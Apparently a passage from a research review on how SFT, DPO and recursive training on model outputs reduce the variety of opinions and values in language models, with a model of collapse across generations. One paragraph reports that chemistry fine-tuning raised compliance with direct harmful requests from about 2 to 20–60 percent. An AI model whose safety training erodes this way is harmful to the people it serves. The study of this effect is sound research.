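Think lost most of its variety in SFT, and DPO then removed little more. The Instruct figure for SFT doesn't show that the model regained variety during that stage, rising from 38 percent of the base model's variety to 62 percent. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of sources and advise against training on answers from only one or two models when variety matters. The recovery suggests that SFT on varied data can restore some of the variety a model lost earlier, which fits the results of fine-tuning on real survey answers. But the two routes also differed in starting point and format, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

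The Instruct route is the more worrying one for persona data. Its last two stages cut variety from 62 percent after SFT to 34 percent. Much persona data enters training at the SFT stage, so ordinary preference training could then narrow what the model had learned. The theory of DPO predicts this narrowing, and Yao, Cai and colleagues saw it on survey questions. However, none of the data in the Instruct route was meant to teach a range of moral views.

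Some of the largest losses in variety were on questions about values, such as those from PRISM, where Think lost 78 percent. Across the tasks, the models' vocabulary generally stayed as varied as before or became more varied while the meanings of their answers converged, so a developer who checked only the wording would have missed the loss.

It is harder to say whether opinions were lost. Base models often wander off the subject, so part of their measured variety may be irrelevant text rather than different opinions. Karouzos and colleagues could separate the loss of wrong answers from real narrowing only on six tasks with checkable answers. The share of lost variety due to real narrowing ranged from less than 10 percent on one set of programming problems to 83 percent on a test of following instructions. They could not separate the two on PRISM because it has no answer key.

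A second measure used software that judges whether one text contradicts another. On PRISM, it still found more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers, but more agreement than contradiction among Instruct's. Think may have kept opposing opinions while expressing them in similar language, or it may have been inconsistent. Karouzos and colleagues say that their measures can't identify which perspectives disappeared. Comparing the models' answers with survey answers after every training stage would identify them. *Spectrum Tuning* made this comparison for base and instruction-tuned models.

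### Repeating the data in later stages

One possible protection is to keep some of the original data in later training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) tested this with a single persona. They trained 3-billion-parameter models from scratch and added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents, all written by one character with fixed values. They wanted the assistant to adopt this character by default.

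Early training on the character affected the model's default answers to moral dilemmas only when the later SFT answers came from the same character. When SFT used ordinary assistant answers, early training gave much less benefit. When the SFT data matched, the models that had seen the character from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. Models that had seen the same comments only near the end of pretraining ranked learning and creativity highest, as did those that had never seen them. A persona can therefore exist in a model without affecting its default answers, and later training helps determine whether it affects them.

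Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Afterwards, all of them followed the character's values less well, although those that had learned the character from the start still followed them better than the others. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Adding 3,000 of the earlier safety examples to the chemistry data prevented most of the damage.

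A developer could mix persona examples into later stages in the same way. However, 5 percent may not be enough, because restoring one consistent set of values is easier than restoring many conflicting views in the right proportions. The chemistry training was also SFT, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether the character would survive reinforcement learning.

### Training on a model's own answers

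Some training repeats the whole process, with one model writing the data for the next. Sampling noise alone can then remove minority views. Suppose an ideal learner copies the frequencies in *n* answers per question, and then writes *n* answers for its successor. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the original chance that two answers match, the expected chance after *g* generations is

$$\mathbb{E}[C_g] = 1 - (1 - C_0)\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^g.$$

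With the 70/20/10 split and ten answers per question, the expected collision ratio reaches 1.75 after twenty generations, when most questions have only one view left. With a hundred answers per question, the ratio is only 1.16 after twenty generations. The expected share of each view stays the same throughout, so averages over many questions would look correct even as individual questions lost their minority views, which the process cannot restore.

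Real models also generalise between questions, which could slow this drift or add a bias of its own. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether a trait grows stronger when models learn from one another's outputs. Under SFT with a fresh model each time, traits mostly held steady or faded, because each copy was imperfect. When a trait did grow, the quality of the text usually fell as well, so a developer would probably notice. Under repeated DPO, however, a trait could grow while a judge model still rated the text as fairly coherent, although the sentences became shorter. If user feedback keeps rewarding one view, repeated preference training could therefore strengthen it without an obvious warning. The experiments measured the strength of a trait but did not count how many people's views remained.

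Political opinions did change in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), in which small models learned from tweets that earlier models had written. Each generation's training started afresh from one of four base models. Over the generations, the share of politically neutral tweets rose, while the share of tweets about subjects other than politics rose only slightly, so the models kept writing about politics but took sides less often.

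This is closer to a blended stance than to a collapse onto the majority view, because neutral text replaced text that took a side. But some people's tweets are neutral too, so the models may have been amplifying a position already in the data. The figures also don't show whether both sides shrank equally.
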